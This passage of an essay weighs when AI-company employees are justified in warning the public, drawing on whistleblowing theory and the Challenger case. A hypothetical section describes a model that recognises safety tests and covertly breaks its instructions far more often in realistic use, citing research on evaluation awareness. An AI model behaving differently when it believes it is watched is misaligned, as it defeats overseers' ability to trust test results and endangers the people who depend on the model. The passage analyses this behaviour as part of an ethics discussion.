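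OpenAI made a similar appeal in October 2026, when it dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, the company accused them of breaking "the trust essential to our work". ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reported that the three feared that what was said about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

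Amanda Askell, who works at Anthropic, disputed Achiam's prediction. She said colleagues had brought her into launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, even though they knew she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience suggests that product teams will work with a critic whose standards they know. But she was describing objections she made inside the company, and Achiam was mostly worried about people who take confidential material outside it. Her experience and Achiam's prediction are also too little evidence to establish how most staff would behave.

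It also matters whom the staff fear. The engineer who recorded the failure has little to fear from the public, who would probably be glad that she did, while the manager who read her memo and released the product anyway has much more. If she worries mainly about annoying him, keeping the memo from outsiders does not make her more candid and may only protect him.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) examines a proposal for independent reviewers to check whether AI companies follow their own safety rules. The paper lists self-censorship by employees as one obstacle, but it also cites research suggesting that employees may tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with upper management. This suggests that employees can be frank even when what they say leaves the company. However, the reviewers would keep most of what they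 heard private, so the research doesn't show that staff would be equally frank if they expected to read their words in the press.

Aviation has a way to let people report safety problems candidly without hiding the problems from others. Pilots in the United States can report hazards and their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes identifying details and makes the reports public so that other crews can learn from them. A pilot who admits that he misread an instrument needs his name kept private, but the airline can still be open about the instrument being easy to misread.

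An employee who warns the public should therefore be careful with her colleagues' words. She can usually report that a safeguard fails without publishing the memo in which a junior engineer admitted building it badly. If she casually leaks things that would have come out anyway, she should expect colleagues to lose trust in her and other safety staff. But if managers already ignore what staff write down, secrecy protects much less useful candour.

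### What attackers and rivals could learn

Achiam's other main objection was that disclosing these companies' confidential information can be "outright dangerous", even with good intentions. Of the arguments for silence, this is the hardest to dismiss, because it is based on public safety, which the employee also wants to protect.

Homewood and colleagues describe what a leak could expose. A thief who obtained a model's weights would have the model itself. The company's know-how about training models, much of it unwritten, could help a competitor or a hostile state build its own. Details of the company's security systems and suppliers could help an attacker find a way in. They cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, someone at Amazon Web Services found a fault during a security review and later used it to access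 Capital One's banking data.

With reviewers, a company can reduce these risks by logging which files they open, making them read sensitive papers in a guarded room and vetting them as it vets its own staff. It can't apply these controls to people who read the information in a newspaper.

Most warnings, however, can leave out the dangerous details. Suppose a researcher knows that a certain sequence of questions gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. If she publishes the questions, anyone can try them. If she says only that the company released the model even though it failed its chemical weapons tests, she gives a criminal far less help, though he does learn that such questions may be worth looking for. Saunders gives an example with even less to exploit. A company might say openly in its own meetings that it doesn't care whether its systems make fair decisions, and an employee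 could report this without revealing anything about how the technology works.

Saunders distinguishes trade secrets, which would let another organisation copy a system and erode the company's competitive advantage, from other confidential information such as internal discussions. The distinction is useful, but it is based on commercial harm rather than danger to the public. A trick that makes training 10% cheaper may be worth a fortune yet harm nobody if it gets out. Fraudsters, however, may find a list of ways to get past a model's safeguards very useful, even if it has no value to a competitor. So an employee who has removed the trade secrets from her warning still has to consider what a malicious reader could do with the rest.

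If an employee warns the public without giving technical details, outsiders can't check her claims. The company can deny them, as Microsoft denied Kokotajlo's account of the Bing test in India, and readers have little evidence for deciding whom to believe. Saunders suggests that an independent body could receive the details in confidence and then, without revealing them, tell the public that the company is not behaving responsibly on a particular issue. The public would still have to trust the body, but as long as the company did not control it, the body would have no stake in the company's reputation.

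People who benefit from secrecy also tend to exaggerate the danger of disclosure. Delmas gives several examples from the US government. Officials said that publishing the Pentagon Papers would endanger troops in Vietnam, but she finds no evidence that it did. They also cited national security to keep prisoners at Guantánamo Bay from seeing the evidence against them, yet security did not suffer when a 2006 court ruling led to fairer trials. AI companies have a commercial reason to do the same, since they can more easily suppress a report that damages sales if they can call it a security risk.

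Her examples are a reason to examine each claim about security, but they don't show that such claims are usually false. Much of what the Pentagon Papers described was already in the past, but someone who copies a model's weights can keep using them for years, and the company can't get them back.

### The employee as self-appointed judge

Achiam also complained that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will", based on their own judgement. "At will" overstates it, since the fourth principle protects people who publish confidential information only after other processes have failed. But in practice the employee decides whether they have failed, and it is not clear why her opinion should prevail over everyone else's.

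Philosophers have worked out this objection most fully for state secrets. Eric Boot (2019) argues in *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing* that citizens who disagree about public matters, but must live under one set of laws, can have an equal say only if they settle those matters by democratic procedures. Under these procedures, elected officials decide what the state may keep secret. An official who leaks a classified document replaces their decision with her own, which gives her a greater say than her fellow citizens. Boot argues that publishing the secret undoes the government's decision, whereas a protester who breaks the law to demand a change of policy leaves the decision with the government.

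Delmas calls leaking state secrets "political vigilantism", because the leaker breaks secrecy rules to challenge how the state uses its power. She and Boot both regard it as a pro tanto wrong but think it can still be the right thing to do, for example to expose war crimes.

Their objection is much weaker when the secret belongs to a private company. Delmas argues that the duty to respect the state's allocation of power depends on democratic legitimacy. The Chinese artist Ai Weiwei published a list of the children who died in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, which his government had failed to compile. Delmas doesn't consider this presumptively wrong, because she thinks the Chinese state seriously lacks legitimacy. Voters did not choose the directors of OpenAI or Anthropic either, and can't remove them.

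Boot quotes the political theorist Rahul Sagar, who objects that when officials leak, vital decisions about national security are "effectively being made by private actors". At a frontier AI company, private actors already make the vital decisions. If a handful of executives release a model they believe has a small chance of causing a catastrophe, they impose that risk on billions of people who had no say. It is odd for those executives to complain when a researcher also acts on her own judgement in a matter that concerns everyone.

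The company can reply that its control over its information has some democratic backing, because democratic legislatures allow firms to own trade secrets and enforce contracts. This is a good reason to let it keep its designs and business plans private, but a much weaker reason to let it hide a grave danger to outsiders. A legislature that has not regulated a risk has usually not approved it. Often it has not considered the risk at all, sometimes because the people who knew about it kept quiet.

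None of this gives the researcher any authority that the executives lack, but warning people about a model takes less authority than releasing it. The executives expose people to the risk, while she tells people about it and leaves the government and the public to decide what, if anything, to do. If she publishes the model's weights instead, she imposes a risk on everyone without their consent, just as she accuses the executives of doing.

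The case for confidentiality would be stronger if accountable institutions made these decisions. Suppose a regulator has seen a researcher's test results, heard the company's answer and allowed the release. If the researcher then publishes confidential material because she disagrees, she overrides a public decision, and Boot's objection applies to her almost as it does to an official. The signatories of the open letter relied on the lack of effective government oversight, so their case for going public weakens as oversight improves.

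An employee who warns the public may also be wrong. The philosopher David Estlund argues that the best evidence that a policy is acceptable can be that it came out of a process designed to find out whether it is. On this view, a junior official, who has only some of the relevant information, should normally defer to the process. The same could be true of a researcher who has read one alarming test result and does not know that another team has since fixed the problem. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Leaks*, describes revealing official secrets as a form of moral risk-taking, and a researcher who makes safety concerns public takes a similar risk.

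Boot answers that some wrongdoing is obvious even to someone with limited information. He adds that people often blow the whistle because those in charge bypassed the process that was supposed to make their decision trustworthy. An AI company deserves deference to the extent that it has such a process. The researcher should hesitate to trust her own view over that of independent experts who tested the model and a review board that read their report, but she has no such reason to defer if the managers cancelled the tests to meet a deadline.

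Boot's third answer is that when reasonable people disagree about a policy, the complaint may be that the public never had a chance to discuss it. Citizens who disagree about whether mass surveillance is justified can still agree that they should have known about it. Similarly, a researcher who is unsure whether her company should build a system that designs its own successors can be confident that the public should know the company is trying. This argument justifies less disclosure than it may seem to, because people can debate such a plan from its general outline, without the technical details.

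Boot argues in *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing* that whistleblowers have no legal or moral right to leak state secrets, and that each disclosure needs its own justification. One of his reasons is that it makes little sense for the law to grant a right to break the law. This applies less clearly to confidentiality agreements, because courts already refuse to enforce some contracts, and breaking a contract is not usually a crime. His other reason, which applies to AI companies too, is that leaks matter because of what the public learns from them, rather than because they let the leaker express herself. If employees have a moral right to warn, its main purpose must be to protect the people who need the warning, and it does not permit employees to publish secrets that would not help those people.

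The blogger thezvi wants employees who decide for themselves what to disclose to face consequences, as a check on their judgment. He thinks the letter's fourth principle goes too far, and that an employee who sees a real catastrophe coming has a duty to break the rules, warn people and accept the consequences. He doesn't think those should include a lawsuit or an industry blacklist. The risk of losing her job would certainly make an employee think twice before leaking something trivial. But her decision would also depend on how badly losing the job would hurt her, and not just on how good her evidence is. A researcher whose visa depends on her job may stay silent about a danger she can prove, while a colleague who has already sold millions of dollars in shares could more easily speak on a hunch.

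## The case that warning is justified when it prevents serious harm

If a grave danger to outsiders can outweigh a promise of confidentiality, an employee needs to know how grave the danger must be and what she must try before going to the press. The best-known answer comes from Richard De George, an American philosopher who helped found the field of business ethics. He thought a public warning is justified by the harm it prevents.

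Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* describes this "harm-preventing view" as the claim that whistleblowing is justified if it starts a causal process that prevents serious harm. Taken literally, this makes justification depend on luck. If two engineers send the same letter to two newspapers and only one editor reads it, only one engineer has acted justifiably. De George's own conditions mostly avoid this problem, because they concern what the employee has already tried and what evidence she has when she decides.

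### De George's five conditions

De George worked out his conditions in a 1981 article on the Ford Pinto, a small car. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it and set the car on fire. Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness before the car went on sale. De George therefore began with a physical defect that engineers could measure, in a product that customers were already driving.

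Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes the original wording, which applies to engineers and other workers in large corporations. They may go public about the safety of a product if:

1. the product will do "serious and considerable" harm;
2. they have told their superiors about their concerns; and
3. after getting no satisfaction from their immediate superiors, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

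For an employee to have a moral obligation to go public, De George added two conditions:

4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right about the danger and that the company's policy is wrong.
5. There is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

An employee who meets the first three conditions has a liberty to warn, and one who meets all five has a duty to warn. Neither the liberty nor the duty gives her a claim against retaliation.

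De George called his conditions for permission a "rule of thumb" and wrote that employees may go public *if* they meet them. An employee who has missed a step may therefore still be justified on other grounds. He was stricter about the obligation to go public, writing that the further conditions "have to be fulfilled" in addition to the first three. On his wording, an employee who never approached the board might still be free to warn the public, but she could not have a duty to.

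*A New Whistleblower Ethic (Part 1)* (2016), a blog post by a whistleblower who had reported alleged violations at a nonprofit called HomeFirst, explains why the theory puts conditions on warning. Citing Hoffman and Schwartz's commentary on De George, *The Morality of Whistleblowing* (2015), it says the conditions exist because employees have a duty of loyalty and because a disclosure might harm the organisation and their colleagues. The blogger thinks that harm to the organisation should not count, because few organisations suffer much and competitors take over the legitimate work of any that close.

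If a warning damages an AI company, its employees may not find new jobs easily, and the competitor that takes over its work could be less careful. In *On complicity theory*, Kline (2006) defends De George's approach partly because of such losses. Governments and the public protect whistleblowers even though a disclosure can ruin a company's reputation and put its employees out of work. People would accept these losses because a disclosure can prevent serious harm. De George's conditions are also useful even if employees owe the company no loyalty, since a manager who hears the concern first can correct an employee who has made a mistake.

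### The Challenger launch

De George's requirement that employees exhaust internal channels is a problem when there is little time. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, feared that the rubber rings sealing the rockets' joints would stiffen in the cold and let hot gas escape.

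According to *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics*, Thiokol told NASA in a teleconference that the shuttle should not launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (about 12°C). Managers at two NASA centres challenged the analysis and objected that Thiokol was in effect introducing new launch criteria the night before the flight. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven astronauts died.

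The harm was serious, and Boisjoly's superiors knew his view. But he had not gone to Thiokol's board, and the shuttle took off just over twelve hours after the teleconference ended. A strict reading would have required him to reach the directors overnight before he could call a reporter.

According to EBSCO, experts generally agree that whistleblowers should start with internal channels whenever possible, but they make an exception for immediate danger. A later version of De George's conditions, in TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, similarly requires the employee to use only as many internal procedures as are reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety. By that standard, Boisjoly had done enough internally by midnight.

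In July 1985, about six months before the launch, Boisjoly had warned Thiokol's vice-president of engineering in writing that a failed joint could kill a crew. The company set up a task force, but he complained that it did not get the support it needed. He therefore had time to go to the board and then, if necessary, to the public. It would be harsh to blame him for hoping that the task force would succeed. But internal channels that are too slow the night before a launch may be fast enough for an employee who starts using them when she first sees the danger.

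The HomeFirst whistleblower complains instead that going up the chain of command exposes the employee. Her managers learn that she is a critic and can punish her in ways that are hard to prove, before anyone outside has heard her concern. TU Delft's reference to "her own safety" allows her to skip a manager who is likely to retaliate. Under the open letter of June 2024, employees would have more freedom than this, because they would be expected to start with an internal process only once the company had an adequate anonymous one.

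### Whether anyone ever has the duty

Even if Boisjoly had done enough inside the company, De George's theory would not have required him to call a newspaper that night. His evidence was real but incomplete. The coldest earlier launch had shown the worst leakage past the seals, but a warm-weather launch had leaked too, and he later told the presidential commission on the accident that he could not quantify his concern. NASA's managers were hardly impartial, but an impartial engineer might also have hesitated. He also lacked strong evidence that publicity would work, since a reporter would have had to understand the problem and get NASA to listen before morning.

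That seems a fair verdict on Boisjoly's position that night. But nearly every employee could say the same about publicity, because few people can have strong evidence in advance that it "will in fact prevent" a harm. The HomeFirst whistleblower raised ten issues, and after more than two years only two had led to even minor changes. If such results are common, hardly anyone has a duty to warn by this standard.

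Suppose a lifeguard thinks she has one chance in three of reaching a drowning swimmer. She shouldn't stay in her chair just because she lacks strong evidence that she will succeed. Whether she should try depends on how much she would improve the swimmer's chances and what she would risk. TU Delft's version of the condition is more reasonable than the original, since it requires only good reason to believe that the warning will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost. But the lifeguard would fail even that test, because one chance in three is not "probably". When many lives are at stake, a modest chance of success should be enough to justify a warning.

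The demand for convincing evidence is easier to defend, because a false alarm can hurt innocent people. Yet if the evidence must be documented, a company can free its staff from the duty to warn by putting nothing in writing. An employee who has good reason to worry but no documents probably shouldn't accuse the company in a newspaper, but she may still have a duty to ask for a proper test or to tell an outside body that could investigate.

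The philosopher Michael Davis thought the theory had deeper problems, which he presented as three paradoxes. Kline calls them the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure. Roughly, whistleblowers suffer far more than people are usually morally obliged to suffer to help strangers, many speak when there is no harm left to prevent, and most fail to prevent harm. Boisjoly's best-known act of whistleblowing was his testimony to the presidential commission after the astronauts had died.

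Kline replied that these supposed anomalies come from misunderstanding the theory or misreading its model cases, including the Challenger and the Pinto. The paradox of missing harm has a good answer, at least for Boisjoly's testimony. An honest account of the accident could still protect people, because NASA planned to keep flying the shuttle and later crews would have depended on the same joints. NASA redesigned the joints before the next flight, in 1988. This answer would not work if NASA had already scrapped the shuttle. One could then say that a false official record is itself a harm, but this stretches the theory far beyond physical dangers such as the Pinto's fires.

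### What the employee stands to lose

A teaching case from Texas A&M University (2017) notes that Boisjoly had a family to support and, at his age, little prospect of finding another job if he was fired. After he spoke publicly about Thiokol's part in the disaster, the company treated him as a traitor and eventually put him on permanent leave, according to Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study Part 7*.

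He did build a new career, and NSPE's *Whistleblowing*, from the American engineers' society, mentions him as an example of a whistleblower who did so. It also explains that retaliation is so predictable that advisers recommend resigning before or while blowing the whistle. Resigning spares the employee a dismissal, but she and anyone who depends on her still lose the income.

How much such losses count in De George's theory depends on the version of his last condition. The wording Lee quotes doesn't mention them. TU Delft's version requires the warning to prevent the harm "at reasonable cost (all things considered)", without specifying who would bear it. The HomeFirst whistleblower takes De George to be asking whether the changes will be worth the risk of retaliation. So an engineer whose warning could prevent one serious injury but would ruin her career might have a duty to warn on the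 first version and none on the third.

Some philosophers think that the retaliation whistleblowers face affects whether whistleblowing is a duty. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, asks whether it is supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires, given that employers demote, bully and fire people for it. Bouville (2008), in *Whistle-Blowing and Morality*, holds that the retaliation is so dreadful that it must be morally permissible not to blow the whistle.

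Serious personal risk may excuse some employees from a duty to warn without excusing all of them. BMJ's *Rescuing the Duty to Rescue* (2014) questions whether the duty to rescue applies only when rescue requires very little sacrifice, and tests this limit against physicians' duties to warn. A psychiatrist whose patient plans to kill someone may have to warn the intended victim, even if she loses the patient and faces a formal complaint, because she accepted that burden when she took up the profession. A safety researcher at an AI company has also taken a job that involves protecting other people, so more can be expected of her than of a colleague in accounts who learns of the same danger.

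The size of the employee's loss matters too. Losing a bonus would not excuse silence about a defect likely to kill hundreds of people, but losing a home might excuse silence about a much smaller danger. This duty would be hard to turn into law because so much depends on circumstances. Vandekerckhove and Tsahuridu (2010) likewise argue in *Risky rescues and the duty to blow the whistle* that a duty to prevent harm by whistleblowing may be defensible but that legislating it is not feasible.

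### Whether a risk of catastrophe is a serious harm

De George wrote about harm that a product "will" do. The Pinto fits this description because, with so many on the road, some drivers were nearly certain to burn, even though any one driver was unlikely to. By contrast, many of the AI catastrophes that employees worry about will probably never happen. *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)*, a teaching exercise about chip testing at the weapons maker Hughes Aircraft, restates De George's condition as a "substantial threat" of serious harm, which covers risks but leaves open how large they have to be.

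Suppose one employee knows that a product will almost certainly kill 500 people, and another knows that an AI model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 10 million. A common way to compare these risks is by expected value, which multiplies each outcome by its probability. The model's expected toll is 10,000 deaths, about twenty times the product's. If expected deaths were all that mattered, the second employee would have a much stronger case for a warning, even though there is a 999-in-1,000 chance that the model would kill no one.

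Some people reject adding up risks this way and instead ask how strong a complaint each individual has. If the first product has a million users, each of them faces a 1-in-2,000 chance of death. The catastrophe could kill any of roughly eight billion people, so each person's chance of dying in it is about 1 in 800,000. Drivers accept a similar risk on a trip of a few hundred miles. On this view, the 500 deaths are the more serious matter.

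But drivers choose to make the trip and benefit from it, while nobody asks the public whether it accepts the risk from the model. Small risks also accumulate. If companies release a hundred models and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is nearly 10%. So if the estimate is roughly right, a risk of this kind should count as a serious harm under De George's first condition.

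Expected-value reasoning assumes an estimate of the risk, which people in practice dispute. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The estimates differed by a factor of a thousand even though the shuttle had already flown 24 times and engineers could test its parts. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

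No such record exists for AI catastrophes. If three specialists estimate the chance of 10 million deaths at 1 in 20, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million, the expected tolls are 500,000, 10,000 and one. The average is 170,000, nearly all of it from the most worried specialist's estimate. An employee who relied on such averages could justify almost any leak by finding someone alarmed enough. However, the lack of a precedent does not show that the danger is small, because the first disaster of any kind has no precedent.

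An employee can avoid some of this difficulty by arguing from what she has observed. If she can show that a safeguard fails, or that a model gives usable help with a biological weapon, other people can judge the probability for themselves. Her evidence then has to convince an impartial observer that the danger is real and that the company has not dealt with it. It does not have to prove that a catastrophe will happen. (Whether she deserves blame if the danger turns out to be smaller than she thought is a separate question.)

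De George's condition about success also needs rewording. An employee cannot have strong evidence that her warning will prevent a catastrophe that probably would not have happened anyway, but she may have good reason to think it will reduce the risk. Halving a 1-in-1,000 chance of 10 million deaths would save 5,000 lives in expectation. People also cannot opt out of a global catastrophe the way they can stop driving a car after hearing that it may catch fire, so a warning about one works only if the company, its customers or a government acts on it.

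### A safety test that the model recognised

Ana, a hypothetical researcher, tests models at a frontier AI company. In three weeks the company will release a model that maintains software for banks and power companies with little supervision. The company's safety rules prohibit selling a model that covertly breaks its instructions in more than 10% of runs. This model did so in 5% of test runs and passed. Ana notices that the model often writes in its reasoning that the task looks like a test. When she rewrites the tasks to resemble ordinary customer work, the rate rises to 25%.

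Her figures come from a worked example by Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*. The differential is the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions like ordinary use. Here the rates are 5% and 25%, so the differential is −20 percentage points, and the model meets the 10% limit in the test but exceeds it in use. They also prove that an overall average cannot reveal such a gap. If the average gives the two conditions equal weight, a model that behaves well in every test and never in ordinary use scores 50%, the same as a model that behaves well half the time in both.

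Companies already face this problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic found internal signs that a model recognised a test in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, but in under 1% of real conversations. They also cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, in which covert behaviour increased when researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about its situation.

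A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, treats these as separate questions. Ana's case would be weak if she had only the model's comments about being tested, but the higher rate on the rewritten tasks makes it much stronger.

The model behaved covertly in a quarter of runs, and it will change software at power companies, where a hidden fault could cut off electricity to a city. Ana can't put a reliable number on the risk, but it is a substantial threat of serious harm. If the model were used only for low-stakes tasks, such as writing birthday cards, she would have little to warn the public about, because covert behaviour does not injure anyone by itself.

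Ana shows her results to her superior, the head of testing, and explains the danger. He replies that the model passed the agreed test and that the release will go ahead. She has reason to conclude that he will do nothing effective.

**Internal procedures.** The company's safety committee meets next week, but the board does not meet until after the release. Ana can write to the committee and to every director the same afternoon. If the committee postpones the release to repeat her experiment, she should wait for the result. If it refuses to look at her results and no director replies before the release date, she has tried internal procedures as far as is reasonable given the danger.

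**Evidence.** Suppose Ana has logs of 200 runs in each condition, with 10 covert acts in the original test and 50 on the rewritten tasks. Chance is very unlikely to explain that gap. An impartial observer would still ask whether the rewritten tasks were harder, or whether Ana scored them more strictly. Vishwarupe and colleagues require the same scoring in both conditions for this reason, and Ana would be wise to have a colleague repeat the work.

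Ana can say that the 5% figure does not hold for work that resembles ordinary use, even if she cannot prove that the model passed because it recognised the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that a documented gap limits what a company can claim about safety, whatever causes the gap.

Ana has good reason to think a warning would reduce the danger, because the power companies could postpone their purchase or insist on a new test, which the AI company could run within days. But she has no strong evidence that a warning would prevent a blackout, since there might not have been one even without it. So on De George's original wording, she may warn the public but has no duty to.

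That wording excuses Ana too easily. A short delay would harm the company far less than a failure could harm everyone else, and few outsiders could discover the problem. She has a pro tanto duty to warn, and losing a year's bonus would not outweigh it. If dismissal would end the health insurance that pays for her child's treatment, she could reasonably refuse to speak under her own name. She should then try to get the results to the power companies anonymously.

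## The case that silence makes employees complicit or denies the public an account

Suppose Ana's company publishes a safety report alongside the new model, stating that the model covertly broke its instructions in only 5% of test runs. Ana ran that test. The company is now using her work to reassure customers about a product she believes is unsafe. That gives her a reason to speak even if no warning from her could prevent a blackout, and De George's conditions leave this reason out.

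Michael Davis based a theory of whistleblowing on the idea that silence can make employees complicit in wrongdoing. Other philosophers argue instead that the public is owed an account of what powerful organisations do. On either view, an employee can be right to speak even if her warning prevents no harm.

### Davis's complicity theory

Complicity is moral responsibility for a wrong that others commit but one's own work contributes to. Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, made complicity central to his theory because he thought De George's approach had a great many exceptions. He observed that whistleblowers are generally "deeply involved in the activity they reveal" (quoted by Oxford University Press). He thought this involvement, more than any power to prevent harm, explains why most of them ought to speak.

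On his theory, an employee has a duty to reveal what she knows to the public, or to someone suitable who acts for it, when:

1. what she would reveal comes from her work for an organisation;
2. she belongs to the organisation voluntarily;
3. she believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in a serious moral wrong;
4. she believes that her work will contribute to the wrong, more or less directly, if she does not publicly reveal what she knows;
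5. she has good grounds for both beliefs; and
6. both beliefs are true.

The list doesn't include harm, the chance of success, or internal channels, but internal channels still matter. If Ana can get the company to correct its report by writing to the safety committee, her work will not mislead anyone, so the fourth condition is not met and she has no duty to go to the press.

If the committee ignores Ana, she probably meets all six conditions. A company seriously wrongs power companies if it tells them a model is safe when it has good reason to doubt that, and her company offers them her test as the evidence.

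Davis meant his theory to solve the three paradoxes he found in De George's. He answers the paradox of burden by arguing that morality demands much more of people who would otherwise take part in a wrong than of people who could help a stranger. For example, people don't have to give up their careers to recover a stranger's stolen savings, but an accountant must refuse her boss's order to hide the theft in the company's books, even if he will fire her for it.

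Davis's theory avoids the paradox of missing harm because it requires only a wrong, not a harm. His test case was Boisjoly's testimony about the Challenger accident. A false official record would have been a serious wrong whether or not the shuttle flew again. Boisjoly still worked for Thiokol and knew its seals as well as anyone. If he had let a misleading account stand, the commission might have believed it partly because the company's own expert had not objected.

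The paradox of failure disappears for a similar reason. An employee who reveals what she knows is no longer helping to conceal it, even if the newspaper buries her story and the company changes nothing.

### Clean hands and the people at risk

Kline used his defence of De George to object to Davis. Governments and the public protect whistleblowers despite the damage a disclosure can do, and it is hard to see why they should do so just to let one employee avoid complicity.

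A defender of Davis could reply that the employee's reason for speaking may differ from the public's reason for protecting her. A doctor refuses to falsify a death certificate because it would be a lie, and the state protects her from retaliation by the hospital because it needs accurate certificates. Similarly, Ana may have a duty to speak because her test is misleading people, while the public protects her because it needs to hear about the test. This reply preserves the duty, but it accepts Kline's point that complicity doesn't explain the employee's claim against retaliation, which has to come from what other people gain when she speaks.

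Complicity is also a poor guide to when an employee has done enough. If Ana objects to the safety report and the company deletes her test from it, her work no longer reassures anyone, so she may no longer be complicit. But the power companies are still about to install the same model. If she then kept quiet because she was no longer complicit, they could fairly complain that she had cared about her own innocence rather than the risk to them.

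Davis's account also has difficulty with former employees. According to CIO Wiki's *Whistleblower*, it covers only people currently inside the organisation. It would therefore exclude eight of the open letter's thirteen signatories, who had already left.

The case of Christopher Wylie suggests that this restriction is a mistake. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes him as one of the first technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. He had worked at Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, and claimed to have come up with the idea of harvesting about 50 million Facebook profiles to target their owners with political advertisements. His disclosures in 2018 led to a series of federal inquiries. Leaving the firm did not undo his part in the scheme. If anything, he had more reason to speak than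 a colleague who had never worked with the data, because people who help cause a problem usually have a special duty to help fix it.

This duty of repair is a natural addition to Davis's theory. An engineer who designed a safeguard and later learns that it has a flaw does not escape responsibility by resigning. But an employee who never contributed to the wrong, such as a receptionist who overhears two executives discussing a hidden test result, is not complicit and has nothing to repair. If she has a duty to warn anyone, it must come from the harm she could prevent.

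### Safety researchers

Safety researchers are an awkward case for the theory, because their work makes dangerous products less dangerous. Suppose Ben, who works with Ana, builds a filter that stops the model from helping people make a nerve agent. The filter works, and the company describes it accurately. Ben still thinks the company is wrong to release the model, because of what Ana found.

Ben's filter doesn't obviously contribute to that wrong. But customers and politicians may trust the company more because it employs people like him. The company can point to the size of its safety team when someone asks whether it is careful, and Ben's good reputation may persuade outsiders who have never read a test result.

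If lending a company credibility in this general way were enough to make someone complicit, nearly every safety researcher at a company that did something seriously wrong would have to denounce it or leave. That would be bad, because the remaining staff would probably be less cautious and the next filter might not work. It also seems unfair to treat Ben as more compromised than a salesman just because the public respects Ben's work more.

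A more plausible test is whether people are relying on something false that the researcher's own work supports. Ana is directly responsible because customers rely on her 5% figure to decide how closely to supervise the model. Ben becomes responsible in the same way if the company tells customers that its safety team approved the release, even though he and others opposed it. He should then ask for a correction, and he can reveal that the team disagreed without publishing anything about how the filter works.

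As Daniele Santoro argues in *Whistleblowing and Complicity in Normative Theorizing on Political Corruption* (2023), an employee's responsibility for an unjust practice also depends on his power to counteract it, which varies within a hierarchy. A head of safety who could have delayed the release and chose not to is more responsible for it than a junior tester whose memo nobody answered.

Oddly, the theory gives engineers who make models more powerful a stronger reason to stop that work than to warn people about it. Suppose one of them comes to believe that the project is seriously wrong because it endangers everyone. Her work will contribute to the project if she keeps quiet, so Davis's fourth condition applies and she has a duty to speak. But her work will contribute just as much if she speaks publicly and keeps doing it.

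Some safety researchers would say they stay because they can do more good inside. This can be a good reason to keep the job, but it is a weaker reason for silence. A researcher who says nothing this year to have influence next year should be able to name a decision she expects to change. Otherwise the argument would excuse her silence for as long as she works there.

### Whistleblowing as part of the job

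Davis and De George both imagine an individual who decides to act against her organisation. The political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola think this picture leaves out a more ordinary kind of whistleblowing. In *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019), they distinguish "Extrema Ratio" views, which treat whistleblowing as an extraordinary act of individual conscience, from "Deontic" views, which treat it as a routine duty within an organisation. They suggest using the two together.

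Their case for the routine duty, as Jing (2024) summarises it in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, begins with the idea that an organisation is a system of interrelated roles governed by rules, which works only if the people in those roles do their parts. On this view, when one of them abuses a role, the whole organisation is failing, and her colleagues have a responsibility to help correct it. Reporting the abuse is part of their jobs, just as checking a colleague's arithmetic is part of an auditor's.

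Ceva and Bocchiola conclude in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* that whistleblowing is a duty as an institutional practice of public accountability, but that as an individual act of dissent it can be praiseworthy without being a duty. In *Whistleblowing, or the Resistance to Institutional Wrongdoing from Within*, they call the wider set of duties an "ethics of office", which requires people who hold a role in an institution to examine and correct it. They want an institution's own members to be primarily responsible for overseeing it.

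This account explains Ana's first steps better than heroism does. Her job is to find out how the model behaves. When she discovers that the official test gives the wrong impression, she has to report it, and she is right to do so even without special courage or proof of catastrophe. The account also gives the company a duty, because she can't make reporting routine by herself. Somebody has to receive the report, have the power to act on it, and tell her what happened.

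It is less clear whether this argument can justify a public warning. Santoro (2023) objects that whistleblowing should remain a last resort, not become a common practice for keeping people answerable. Part of the dispute arises because "whistleblowing" can refer to both internal reports and public leaks. A memo to a safety committee can be routine, while every leak to a newspaper can hurt colleagues and expose secrets, so one can accept Ceva and Bocchiola's view of internal reports and still agree with Santoro about leaks.

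Jing makes the more serious objection that the account assumes organisations that are already transparent and work fairly well, where wrongdoing is an occasional lapse. Intelligence agencies such as the CIA and the KGB are secretive by nature, and colleagues there may all be following instructions when they do wrong. Appealing to the duties of a role doesn't help much if the organisation designed that role to keep the wrongdoing going.

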